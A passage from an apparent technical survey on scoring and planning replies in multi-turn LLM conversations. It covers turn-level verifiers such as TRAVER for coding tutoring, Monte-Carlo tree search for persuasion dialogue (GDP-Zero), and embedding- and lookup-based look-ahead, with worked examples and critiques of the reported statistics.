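- $d_t = T - t$ is the number of turns left, where $T$ is the total number of turns in the conversation.
- $o_t$ is 1 if the reply contributes to the student's eventual success and 0 if it does not, so $2o_t - 1$ is either +1 or −1.

A good reply raises the label by one step and a bad reply lowers it by one step, but never below 0. The step is the remaining distance to 1 divided by the number of turns left, including the current one. If only the fourth of eight replies is bad, the labels are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.44, 0.63, 0.81 and 1.

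Training then minimises the squared error between scores and labels:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(V_\theta\big(g^{(i)}, s_t^{(i)}, y_t^{(i)}\big) - v_t^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training conversations and $T_i$ is the number of turns in conversation $i$. The verifier computes the score $V_\theta$ from the task $g$, the history $s_t$ and the reply $y_t$. Training adjusts the verifier's weights $\theta$.

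### What the labels amount to

The formula could single out a bad reply if each reply had its own label, but Wang and colleagues labeled whole conversations. They used conversations after which the student completed the task as positive examples and a random sample of the others as negative examples. The simplest way to apply the formula to such data is to give every turn its conversation's label.

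In a successful conversation, the labels are then $v_t = t/T$. To see this, suppose that $v_{t-1} = (t-1)/T$. The remaining distance is $(T-t+1)/T$, and dividing it by $d_t + 1 = T-t+1$ leaves $1/T$, so the label rises by exactly $1/T$ at each turn. Over eight turns the labels are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and so on up to 1. In a failed conversation, every label is 0. (Wang and colleagues intended later turns to earn larger rewards, but with a shared mark each turn of a successful conversation adds the same amount.)

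Squared error is smallest when the verifier predicts the average label. If all conversations have the same length $T$, the ideal verifier is therefore

$$V^*(g, s_t, y_t) = \frac{t}{T}\; P^{\pi}(\text{success} \mid g, s_t, y_t)$$

The superscript $\pi$ refers to the tutors in the training conversations, which were several language models working without a verifier or knowledge tracing. The probability is $Q^\pi$ from the first section, with a reward of 1 for success. All candidate replies at a given turn share the same $t$ and $T$, so the ideal verifier ranks them by the student's chance of success if a tutor without a verifier takes over after each one.

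Leaving some failures out of the training data makes the verifier's scores too high to read as probabilities, but it does not change their ranking. If the data include all the successes and half of the failures, a turn with a true 55% chance of success scores about 71%, and one with a 74% chance scores about 85%.

Training the verifier on conversations from a mixture of tutors causes a subtler problem. On its own, GPT-4o was a much better tutor than Qwen2-7B, so a reply that reads like GPT-4o's predicts success partly because GPT-4o probably wrote the rest of that conversation too. When Llama writes all the replies, the verifier scores a candidate that resembles GPT-4o's style too highly, because GPT-4o won't write the later turns. Training only on conversations from the base model in use avoids this, but makes the data less varied.

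### No credit for individual turns

If the assistant sends a confusing hint at turn 3 and the student recovers and passes, the hint gets the same label as a perfect one. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how common such turns can be in agents, which are language models that act in a simulated environment. In two benchmarks, about 40% of a small model's actions in successful attempts were "unreasonable", meaning they did not match any valid step in a reference built from successful attempts. They also inserted four unreasonable steps into the history of one successful attempt, without changing the state of the environment. Of 50 continuations from that point, 58% succeeded, compared with 82% without the inserted steps. This is only one case, but it suggests that a successful conversation can contain turns that made success less likely.

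In principle, such noise averages out because confusing hints precede failure more often than good ones do. But no two tutoring sessions have the same history, so the verifier has to learn from many broadly similar cases.

Success also depends mostly on factors other than the reply. Suppose the chance of success is 20% in half of the histories and 80% in the other half, depending on the task and the student, and that the choice of reply raises or lowers it by 5 percentage points. The reply then accounts for less than 3% of the predictable variation. A verifier that ignored the reply could still achieve a low training loss, but it would be useless for choosing among candidates, because they all share one history and would get the same score.

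### The effect of length and timing

TRAVER's conversations can end before the eighth turn, so $T$ varies. At turn 3, the label is 3/4 in a successful four-turn conversation and 3/8 in a successful eight-turn one. Suppose one reply leads to success in 70% of conversations, always at turn eight, and another in 50%, always at turn four. Their expected labels are 0.7 × 3/8 = 0.26 and 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.38, so a verifier that predicts these expected labels exactly scores the second reply higher, even though it leads to success less often.

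A preference for short sessions may be reasonable, since students' time matters, but a developer should choose how strong it is. Setting $T$ to 8 for every conversation removes this preference. A developer who wants shorter sessions can subtract a small fixed amount from the final reward for each turn, which makes explicit how much reward an extra turn must add to be worthwhile.

The rising labels also give later turns more weight in training. If the verifier's score at turn $t$ is $\frac{t}{T}\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is its implied estimate of the chance of success and $o$ is the actual result (1 or 0), the squared error is $(t/T)^2(\hat{p} - o)^2$. Turn 8 therefore counts 64 times as much as turn 1. In an eight-turn conversation, the last three turns carry 73% of the total weight and the first three only 7%. At turn 1, a gap between a 55% and a 74% chance of success shrinks to 0.024 in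 the scores, so a small error can reverse it. Such errors matter because the first replies shape the rest of the session. Using $o$ as the label for every turn would keep the same ideal ranking without this imbalance.

### One step better than the old tutors

Choosing the reply with the highest $Q^\pi$ at every turn produces a tutor at least as good as $\pi$. This is a classical result called policy improvement. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, prove a version for imperfect selection. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average $Q^\pi$ of the replies that $\pi$ would write after history $s$. The steered system is at least as good as $\pi$ if

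$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(s, y) - V^\pi(s)\,\big] \ge 0$$

where $y$ is the selected reply and the average runs over the histories that the steered system reaches (their version gives later turns less weight). Selection can thus make some bad choices as long as it is better than random on average. But the condition concerns the steered tutor's own conversations, while TRAVER's verifier learned from those of unsteered tutors. Its accuracy on held-out conversations of the old kind does not establish the condition.

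The improvement is also limited to one step, because the scores are estimated with the old tutor writing all later replies. Suppose the tutor can either give a direct hint, after which 70% of students succeed, or ask the student to trace the code, after which 90% succeed with a good follow-up and 50% without one. If the old tutor follows up well 40% of the time, the question scores 0.66, so the verifier ranks it below the hint. If using the verifier raises the share of good follow-ups to 80%, the question's true value becomes 0.82, but its score stays at 0.66.

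As in Iterative Value Refinement, the remedy is to train a new verifier on the steered system's output, which here consists of whole tutoring sessions, and repeat. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* describes this cycle for µCODE, a method in which a model revises programs after seeing the results of running them. In each round, the current model produces new attempts, a verifier learns from them and guides a search, and the model learns from what the search finds. When the base model stays fixed, the last step is skipped and only the verifier is retrained.

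### Testing the tutor on simulated students

Wang and colleagues tested TRAVER with their own protocol, DICT (Dialogue for Coding Tutoring), on 100 tasks from 25 code repositories. They divided the tasks into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the groups so that each was tested once. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student because its training data ended before the repositories appeared.

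The protocol includes three levels of student. Beginners receive only the task, intermediate students also receive some of the dependencies (for example, half), and advanced students receive the surrounding code as well. After each turn, another language model with access to all the information checks whether the tutor has reached the goal. Without this check, tutors tended to stop too early. Sessions last at most eight turns.

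The simulated student then reads the conversation in its prompt and writes the function. The prompt includes only the last 60 words of each tutor reply, to imitate limited memory. This limit probably has little effect, since the tutor is also instructed to use at most 60 words.

The main measure, the pass rate, is easy to misread. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes all the tests. If $c$ of $m$ generated programs pass,

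$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. The reported rate is the mean of Pass@1, Pass@3, Pass@5 and Pass@10. If two of ten programs pass, these are 20%, 53%, 78% and 100%, so the student scores 63% although only one program in five works. A student who can submit only once, as in the rainfall course, would do worse than the reported figures suggest.

The protocol also does not distinguish learning from copying. In one published session, TRAVER dictates lines such as "loss = loss ** 2", which the student can reuse in the test. Training a verifier on these outcomes does not penalize turns that give the solution away, so the course would need a separate check to enforce its ban on writing the function.

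### What the verifier added

Without any tutoring, the pass rate was 21.2%. The table shows the results with tutoring, with the spread after each figure.

| Tutor | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 34.9% ± 5.4 | 38.7% ± 5.6 |
| Knowledge tracing only | 35.1% ± 5.1 | 39.8% ± 3.2 |
| Verifier only | 35.8% ± 3.8 | 41.7% ± 2.7 |
| Both (TRAVER) | 39.3% ± 6.9 | 43.7% ± 1.3 |

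With knowledge tracing, the verifier added about 4 points for both base models. Without it, the verifier added 3 points for GPT-4o but only 0.9 for Llama. Perhaps knowledge tracing makes Llama's candidates more useful, but the differences are too small to be sure. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five groups of tasks, the verifier's gain with knowledge tracing is about 1.1 standard errors for Llama and 2.5 for GPT-4o. Comparing results group by group could be more precise, because some groups are harder for every tutor.

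An oracle that gave students all the reference knowledge before the test reached 51.9% ± 3.7. Adding the verifier to GPT-4o with knowledge tracing closed about a third of the remaining gap to the oracle. Self-Refine, in which GPT-4o criticises and rewrites its own replies, reached 40.6%, and TreeInstruct, which plans a tree of questions, reached 39.8%.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of candidates for Llama. The pass rate rose from 35.1% with one candidate to 39.3% with 20, while the team's fitted curve suggests that total token use, including prompts, roughly tripled. Given the same candidates, the trained verifier outperformed both random selection and a language model asked to reason step by step and choose the best.

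The straight line is surprising because, in the earlier calculation with normally distributed scores, five candidates already give about 62% of the gain from 20. On the fitted line, they give only about a fifth. With five measurements and spreads this large, the true shape could easily be different, and the experiment does not show where over-optimisation would begin. The candidates may also have been rather alike because the team generated them at a temperature of 0.4. A higher temperature might give the verifier a more varied set to choose from.

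TRAVER's advantage shrank when GPT-4o played the student. With Llama as the tutor, TRAVER reached 48.1%, compared with 46.7% for the plain tutor. With GPT-4o as the tutor, it reached 52.2%, compared with 51.2%. Wang and colleagues regard the main trends as unchanged, but these gains of 1.4 and 1.0 points are well within the spreads, which run from 3.0 to 4.9. The oracle reached only 55.0%, so there was less room for improvement. The verifier may also have learned what helps Mixtral in particular. Its scores depend on how students respond, so it needs new training data for a new population of students, as it does for a new base model.

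Three graduate students with programming backgrounds also compared 90 pairs of transcripts, 30 for each of the three rival tutors, all with GPT-4o as the tutor. Against the plain tutor, the judges preferred TRAVER for proactivity in 42.2% of judgements and the plain tutor in 26.7%, with ties in the rest. The figures were 40.0% and 33.3% for adaptability, and 24.4% and 25.6% for coherence, where TRAVER showed no gain. Agreement between the judges was moderate, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.45. These judgements cover the whole system, so they cannot be used to isolate the verifier's contribution. The judges also only read the sessions, and how well simulated students represent real ones is a separate question.

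### Other ways to label a turn

Scoring every turn with the conversation's final result requires nothing beyond the conversations. *UserRL* (2025), which trains assistants with simulated users, compares ways of spreading rewards over turns, including equal credit and discounted future reward. If the only reward is 1 for success on the eighth turn, a discount factor of 0.9 would give the first turn 0.48 and the last turn 1. Such schemes change how much each turn counts but add no information about which replies helped.

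**Sampled continuations** can be used to label each reply with the share that succeed, as in Math-Shepherd, but a simulated user has to take part in each continuation. For one eight-turn conversation, sampling eight continuations after each of the first seven replies requires about 224 extra turns and 56 runs of the tests. The resulting labels are still rough, because it takes about 50 continuations per reply for the difference between success rates of 55% and 74% to reach two standard errors.

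*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) reduces computation by sampling extra continuations at only some points in a conversation. The method selects these points before the reply or its outcome is known, so the choice cannot favour replies that happened to turn out well. Sampling suits tasks with a trusted user simulator and an automatic test.

**Temporal-difference learning** labels each turn with the verifier's own estimate of success after the user replies. Suppose the student replies to a hint with "Oh, the last spell never gets compared", and the verifier estimates a 0.8 chance of success. The hint's label is 0.8, even if a bad reply at turn 7 later ruins the session. This method gives credit to individual turns and works with recorded conversations, including real ones. It suits long conversations and large logs, but the first estimates are nearly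 arbitrary, and errors at one turn spread to the labels of earlier turns.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, limit this problem by averaging the two kinds of label, the temporal-difference estimate and the reward observed from that turn on. Their assistant must identify which object in a shop the user means. It gets a reward of 1 for the right object and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question it asks. Suppose the assistant asks a question, the verifier scores the next state at 0.7, and the assistant then answers correctly. The temporal-difference estimate is −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6 and the observed reward is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so the label for the question is 0.75.

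A frozen language model proposes one question and one answer, and the verifier chooses between them. The verifier scores each option with the lower of two value estimates, so it is less likely to choose an option that one estimate overrates. The system chose the best number of questions more consistently than two methods that trained the language model. The user was a script that always answered truthfully, so the labels were much cleaner than those a tutor could expect.

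**Human marks** cost the most per label because someone has to read the conversation up to each turn. They also share a weakness with preference data, since annotators have to guess what a reply would lead to. They make the most sense for qualities that no test measures, such as whether a hint gives away too much or sounds condescending.

**A prompted judge** is a language model that scores each turn according to written instructions. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends it when continuations are hard to collect, as in conversations with real users, while acknowledging that the labels will be noisier. Calibrating the judge or using several judges can reduce this noise. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) has the judge compare several strategies side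 by side, predicting for each how the conversation will go and how fully the speaker will reach their goal. This focuses the judge on each strategy's effect on the outcome, which is the right thing to assess, though its forecast may be wrong.

A judge can also choose replies directly, without labels. Bhandari and colleagues tested this on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, with two base models and two stronger models as judges. At each turn, the judge saw all the candidate actions and picked the one most likely to make progress. With eight candidates, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2%. K2-Horizon-375B's rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and to 76.7% with eight. Agents also needed 40–50% fewer turns, mainly because the judges rejected unproductive actions. Even so, selection multiplied the total number of output tokens by 3.6 to 8.7.

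In the TRAVER experiment, prompting a model to choose a reply worked less well than using a trained verifier. The difference from Bhandari and colleagues' results may be due to the strength of their judges, which solved many more of the tasks than the base models did. Terminal commands may also be easier to judge than hints. A developer with access to a much stronger model can try it as a judge before collecting training data, but should also check whether it would do better writing the replies itself.

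### Turn-level critics that only guide training

Many recent systems score turns to retrain the language model, and researchers usually call the scorer a critic. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that a good training critic is not necessarily a good verifier. Its critic estimates a value for each turn and each token, and learns both by temporal differences. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this critic reached success rates of 95.5% on simulated household tasks and 76.0% on a shopping site.

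But VETTA's turn value describes the history before the reply, so it is identical for all candidates and cannot rank them. This works in training because the method compares that value with what happens afterwards. To select a reply, a developer would need a score that includes the reply. One of VETTA's findings could still help reduce the computing time verifiers need. A critic with only the first two of the base model's 28 layers led to better results than a full-size one and took about 90% less computing time.

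*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic that comes closer to what the coding assistant needs. In one of its tasks, an assistant asks a simulated colleague about missing requirements, then writes a function that must pass ten hidden tests. The critic scores every reply and is trained so that the scores add up to a higher total for the better of two conversations. It also sees the reference solution, which the assistant does not, so it can recognise when a question uncovered an important requirement. Retraining the assistant with these scores improved success by 6 points over other methods.

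A critic that reads the reference solution can't serve as a verifier in ordinary use, because nobody has the solution in advance. A programming course does, so it could show the solution to the verifier but keep it out of the prompt of the model that writes the hints. This would also make the hints less likely to leak the solution.

In critics for emotional conversations, the choice of label determines what counts as a good turn. *EIBench* (2026) rewards a reply when a simulated user becomes less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of the final outcome. In *PEER* (2025), a trained judge checks each step of the assistant's reasoning and its reply. Both give detailed feedback on single turns, but a verifier trained only on such labels would ignore how a turn affects the rest of the conversation, as the response-level verifiers discussed earlier do.

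| Work | Source of the turn scores | Setting | Use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (TRAVER) | Outcome of the whole conversation | Coding tutor | Selection |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Temporal differences and observed reward | Identifying an object | Selection between a question and an answer |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Stronger model as judge | Terminal tasks | Selection |
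| Chen and colleagues (VETTA) | Temporal differences | Simulated environments | Training |
| Zhou and colleagues | Preferences between whole conversations | Programming and web design | Mainly training |
| *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* | Includes sampled continuations | Goal-directed conversation | Training |
| *EIBench* | Simulated user's change of state | Emotional conversation | Training |
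| *PEER* | Trained judge | Empathetic conversation | Training |

TRAVER is the only one of the reply-selection methods that chooses among many free-form replies in a conversation. The evidence for trained turn-level verifiers in dialogue therefore comes largely from one set of experiments with simulated students.

### Building a verifier for the coding course

For the rainfall course, the natural starting point is a log of sessions with the unsteered assistant, including each session's test result. Labeling every turn in a session with that result is simpler than using TRAVER's rising labels. The share of hidden tests passed would be a more informative label than 1 or 0, since a student who fixes one of two bugs has made some progress.

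Sampled continuations are too expensive for labelling every turn, but they make a good test set. The developer could take 100 histories from different stages of the sessions, write two clearly different replies to each and simulate 50 continuations of every reply. These 10,000 partial conversations would cost roughly $250 at the rate Laban and colleagues paid for their simulations, about 2.5 cents each.

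The verifier should then give the higher score to the reply that led to more successes, at least where the gap is large. Both replies in a pair share the same history, so this test catches a verifier that has learned only to recognise strong students and easy tasks. Half of the histories should come from sessions steered by the verifier. If the verifier's accuracy is clearly lower on those, the developer needs to retrain it on steered sessions before raising the number of candidates.

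## Looking ahead by simulating what follows a reply

A turn-level verifier uses the outcomes of past conversations to predict how the current one will end. The software can instead simulate the rest of the conversation from each candidate reply, with a language model playing the student, and send the candidate with the best average outcome. The developer runs the same kind of simulation once, in advance, for the test set proposed for the coding course, but look-ahead runs it while the student waits for a hint.

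In its simplest form, look-ahead has five steps:

1. The base model writes several candidate replies.
2. A user simulator, the model that plays the student, answers one of them.
3. The base model and the simulator carry on to the end of the session.
4. A program or a verifier scores the outcome.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 $m$ times for every candidate and sends the one with the highest average score.

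The average is

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, y_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r\big(s^{(j)}_{H+1}\big)$$

where $s^{(j)}_{H+1}$ is the full transcript of simulation $j$. It estimates $Q^\pi$, the expected reward of sending reply $y_t$ after history $s_t$. This requires no log of past sessions and no training. The policy $\pi$ can also be the current assistant with all its steering, whereas a trained verifier's scores assume that an older tutor writes the later replies.

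But the estimate is noisy. In the first tutoring example (55% against 74%), eight simulations per reply identify the better one only 78% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

Simulation also takes time. At the third of eight turns, a simulated session needs six more student messages and five more replies, so four candidates with eight simulations each require 352 messages for a single hint. The simulations can run in parallel, but the 11 messages within each must be generated in order, which takes 22 seconds at two seconds per message. Stopping after a turn or two and letting a verifier score the unfinished session shortens the wait but brings back the verifier's errors.

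The simulator should play a different student each time, with a different misunderstanding that fits the transcript. If it always plays the same one, a full answer that happens to suit that student will score higher than a clarifying question that would have helped every student.

### Searching over dialogue moves

The software can also use tree search, which simulates some candidates more often than others and compares the assistant's later choices too. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduced an early example, GDP-Zero, whose goal is to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The version of ChatGPT available in April 2023 performs every task in the search without additional training, using a different prompt for each.

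The search chooses among seven dialogue moves, including a logical appeal, an emotional appeal, a question about the charity and a request for a donation. One simulation goes through four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current conversation, the software repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches the end of a branch. ChatGPT writes the persuader's messages and the user's answers along the way.
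2. Expansion. ChatGPT suggests a next move 15 times, and the software turns the counts into probabilities for the new moves. Every new move gets the same starting value, $Q_0$.
3. Evaluation. The software adds a question asking whether the user would like to donate, and ChatGPT answers it ten times in the user's role. Each answer counts between −1 for a refusal and 1 for a donation, and the average is the value of the branch.
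4. Back-up. The software updates the visit count and the average value of every move on the path.

The selection score of move $a$ at point $s$ in the tree is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ controls how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried.

Suppose there are only two moves and $c = 1$. Move A has an average value of 0.5 after four visits, and move B has 0.4 after one. With five visits in all, A scores $0.5 + \sqrt{5}/5 \approx 0.95$ and B scores $0.4 + \sqrt{5}/2 \approx 1.52$. The search tries B despite its lower average, because one visit is weak evidence. If the new outcome is 0.8, B's average rises to $0.4 + (0.8 - 0.4)/2 = 0.6$. In the next round, A scores 0.99 and B 1.42, so the search tries B again.

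After the last simulation, the software picks the most visited move. It then sends the best-scoring message that ChatGPT wrote for that move during the search.

### Why the tree stores moves instead of messages

GDP-Zero uses open-loop search, in which each node of the search tree stands for a sequence of moves, such as "logical appeal, then request for a donation". When the search returns to a node, ChatGPT writes new messages, until the software has stored three versions and starts drawing from those. The value of a sequence is therefore an average over several ways the conversation might go. In an ordinary search tree, each node would stand for one exact transcript, so a single unlikely answer from the simulated user would affect everything below it.

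Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT judge replies from both kinds of tree against those of human persuaders. The open-loop tree's replies won 91.1% of comparisons and the ordinary tree's won 88.1%. When the base model was Codex, which is older, the open-loop tree won 45.5% and the ordinary tree 39.2%.

The open-loop tree can undervalue a question because the next move in a stored sequence cannot depend on the user's answer. Suppose the coding assistant asks students to trace the code, and half of them find the bug. Moving on to the next bug then succeeds with 90% of those who found it and 30% of those who did not, an average of 60%. Explaining the loop succeeds with 60% and 70% respectively, an average of 65%. The search has to use the same follow-up for every student, so it rates the tracing question at 65% and would choose a direct hint with a 70% success rate instead. In the actual conversation,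 the assistant will see each student's answer and can choose the better follow-up, which raises the tracing question's success rate to 80%.

### What the search gained

The main comparison used 154 points in 20 recorded conversations. At each point, ChatGPT judged whether the reply with planning or the reply without it was more persuasive.

| Simulations | Starting value $Q_0$ | Time per turn | Planned reply preferred |
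|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 18 s | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 36 s | 50.9% |
| 20 | 0 | 75 s | 53.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 740 s | 59.3% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 36 s | 57.8% |

At the default starting value, ten simulations did no better than a coin toss. This is not surprising, since ten simulations over seven moves come to fewer than two per move. Fifty simulations helped, but took 12 minutes per reply, which is too long for a conversation. The last row suggests that tuning the starting value can help nearly as much as running five times as many simulations, though the spread over three runs was about 3 points.

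The same model wrote both replies and judged them, and it tended to choose longer ones. When the two replies were identical, it chose the first 95% of the time, so the team randomised the order. The comparisons also cover single replies in old conversations, so they do not show whether planning leads to more donations.

A second experiment used live conversations with paid participants. Of 216 people, 111 completed valid surveys. Forty of them had talked to GDP-Zero, 35 to plain ChatGPT and 36 to RAP, a system that chooses moves using expert-written rules. GDP-Zero ran ten simulations with a starting value of 0.25 and took about 35 seconds per turn.

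| Rating | RAP | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 | None |
| Raised my intention to donate (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 | p < 0.01 |
| Strong arguments | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 | p < 0.05 |
| Convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 | p < 0.01 |
| Manipulative (lower is better) | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 | p < 0.01 |
| Natural | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 | p < 0.01 |
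| Coherent | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.42 | p < 0.05 |

GDP-Zero showed no significant advantage in relevance or variety of strategy. The reported significance levels also look overstated. In an ordinary two-sided t-test against ChatGPT, using the published averages and spreads, only the rise in intention is significant at the 1% level. The ratings for manipulation, naturalness and coherence are significant at the 5% level, but those for strong and convincing arguments are not. Of the missing participants, 74 never reached or finished the survey. If some of them gave up during the long waits, the people who rated GDP-Zero were the more patient ones.

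Planning seems to have helped most with reluctant users. In the recorded conversations, with the live experiment's settings, the judge preferred the planned reply 70.6% of the time after a negative user message and 59.3% after a positive one. This pattern makes sense for tutoring too, where a tutor's choice of reply can help or hurt a stuck student more than one who is nearly done.

### Planning between embeddings

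GDP-Zero spends most of its time generating text. Each simulation needs 15 suggested moves and ten answers about donating, in addition to the messages, so ten simulations take more than 250 model outputs. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCOPE, a system that simulates the conversation using embeddings instead of generating text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so similar texts get similar numbers.

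Before deployment, the developer trains small networks on many recorded chats. One predicts how the assistant's next reply will change the conversation's embedding, and another predicts how the user's answer will change it. A reward model $F$ estimates the reward at each embedding. To imitate the randomness of real answers, SCOPE can draw from four separately trained versions of each network. Training them took 6 to 8 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics card.

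During a conversation, the base model writes the candidate replies and the software computes their embeddings. The tree search then runs entirely on these embeddings. The reward for a turn is $F(\tilde{s}') - F(\tilde{s})$, the change in $F$ over that turn. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the change in $F$ from the start of the simulated conversation to its end, so the search looks for the reply that leads to the best predicted end point.

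Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on 100 conversation openings, with a language model playing the user for five turns. The two rewards were the total length of the user's messages, as a rough measure of engagement, and low harmfulness of the conversation. One second of planning with SCOPE achieved higher rewards on both measures than 70 seconds of tree search with a language model. With up to three seconds of planning, SCOPE also beat a simpler method that picks the reply with the best immediate reward, whether or not that method simulated one answer. The user's messages were about 150 tokens longer in total, and the user asked 3.3 questions per conversation instead of about 3.0, which is consistent with greater engagement. Looking further ahead helped up to a depth of about four turns.

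The saving comes with a loss of detail. The team proves that planning on embeddings picks the same reply as planning on text if every conversation has its own embedding and the learned networks are exact, but they acknowledge that neither condition may hold in practice. With one type of network, the predicted harmfulness was often wrong even when the predicted embedding was close to the real one, and they had to add a separate training target to correct it.

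In the coding course, a single character can determine whether a function passes the tests. Changing "<" to "<=" in a student's code may barely change its embedding, so SCOPE would predict test results poorly. It is better suited to broad qualities such as tone. The engagement reward would also be a bad choice for tutoring, since confused students may write long messages.

### Replacing the simulated user with a lookup

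A table can simulate the user when the possible answers are few and known. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*. Their system, CUP, has five turns to find the one item a user wants, such as a film or a beauty product, among 300 candidates. It keeps a probability for each candidate. At every turn it either recommends an item or asks about an attribute, offering a few options.

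A language model proposes the questions, and a tree search then runs 50 simulations to choose among the actions. In these simulations the software looks up the user's answer, so if the hypothetical target is a comedy, the answer to a question about genre is "comedy". The search favours questions that would narrow down the candidates most, and it subtracts a small penalty for each turn and a larger one for a wrong recommendation.

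The simulations don't call a language model, so running more of them takes little extra time. With 50 simulations, CUP made about 2.5 model calls per turn for films and 2.7 for household goods, and the search took 4.3 and 9.4 seconds, respectively. Going from 10 to 100 simulations added only about 15% to the time.

The experiments also separate the benefit of looking several steps ahead from the benefit of asking informative questions. These are success rates with Qwen3-4B as the base model:

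| Choice of action | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Most informative next question | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Tree search, ignoring informativeness | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Full CUP | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Adding a lookahead of several steps to the choice of the most informative next question improved results by 13 to 18 points. Ling and colleagues also adapted GDP-Zero's search to the task, where it succeeded 48–59% of the time, about as often as random choice within CUP. GDP-Zero does not track which candidates remain possible, and that information is most of what a planner needs in this task.

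These results depend on a very cooperative user. The language model playing the user was given the correct option in its prompt, so the lookup predicted its answers well. Real customers may reply "either is fine" or want something that the catalogue doesn't list. The lookup also ignores wording, so it doesn't distinguish a clear question from a clumsy one or predict that a fourth question will annoy the customer. The team suggests having a language model generate possible goals for open-ended tasks, but has not tested this.

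Simulated answers can also improve a recommendation before the customer sees it. *Search-Based Interaction For Conversation Recommendation via Generative Reward Model Based Simulated User* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user that reads the conversation, estimates how likely the customer is to accept each recommended item and criticises the list. In one example, the customer has mentioned horror and comedy, the system recommends only a horror film, and the simulated user asks for more comedy. The recommender then revises its list, and a beam search keeps the most promising versions. With one round of feedback, the method did better than the strongest comparison system on one set of film conversations.

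The simulated user in this method has no access to the customer's real preferences, so it can only make explicit what the conversation already implies. Look-ahead in general can show that a question is worth asking, but the system has to ask the real user to get new information.

### Searching before the conversation starts

A developer can also run the slow search in advance and train a fast model on its choices. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) do this in *Preference Tree Optimization* for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people change habits such as smoking. At each turn of a simulated session, the counsellor model writes several replies. The conversation continues from each reply for five more messages in total, with GPT-3.5 playing the patient, and GPT-3.5 then scores each branch. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a training pair if their scores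 differ by at least 0.1. The counsellor, Llama-2-7B, learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, and the cycle repeats seven times.

The untrained model scored 3.45 on average. The best version trained without look-ahead reached 3.78, and the best with look-ahead reached 3.98. The difference between these two was not significant overall (p = 0.08), only on the questions about the working relationship between counsellor and patient, where the scores were 3.59 without look-ahead and 3.78 with it (p = 0.03). The scores also varied less with look-ahead. Because GPT-3.5 both played the patients and did the scoring, the results show that look-ahead makes some difference in simulation but are weak evidence about real patients.

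This method changes the base model's weights. A developer who wants to keep them fixed could instead use the same pairs to train a turn-level verifier.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, keep the weights of several language models fixed and choose which model should write each reply. The user's follow-up questions depend on which model replied, so the best model for one turn may not be the best for the whole conversation. Their system, DialRouter, first runs a tree search on training conversations, with ten simulations per decision. One language model simulates the user, and another checks how many of the user's listed requirements the conversation has fulfilled. A small network then learns to imitate the search's choices. DialRouter also finds a similar moment in the stored searches and gives the network what followed, to help it anticipate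 what comes next.

The table gives the average share of requirements fulfilled over three kinds of conversation, with three models to choose from in each family.

| Method | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| DialRouter, no search during the conversation | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| One-step search during the conversation | 83.9% | 79.7% |
| Full tree search during the conversation | 89.8% | 86.5% |

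DialRouter achieved a little under half of the full search's improvement over the best single model, using only a small network and a lookup that takes 0.01 seconds. Training the network on choices that looked one step ahead, rather than further, lowered its average with the Qwen models from 83.3% to 79.8%. The search figures are best read as upper limits, because the search used the same simulated user and scoring model as the test.

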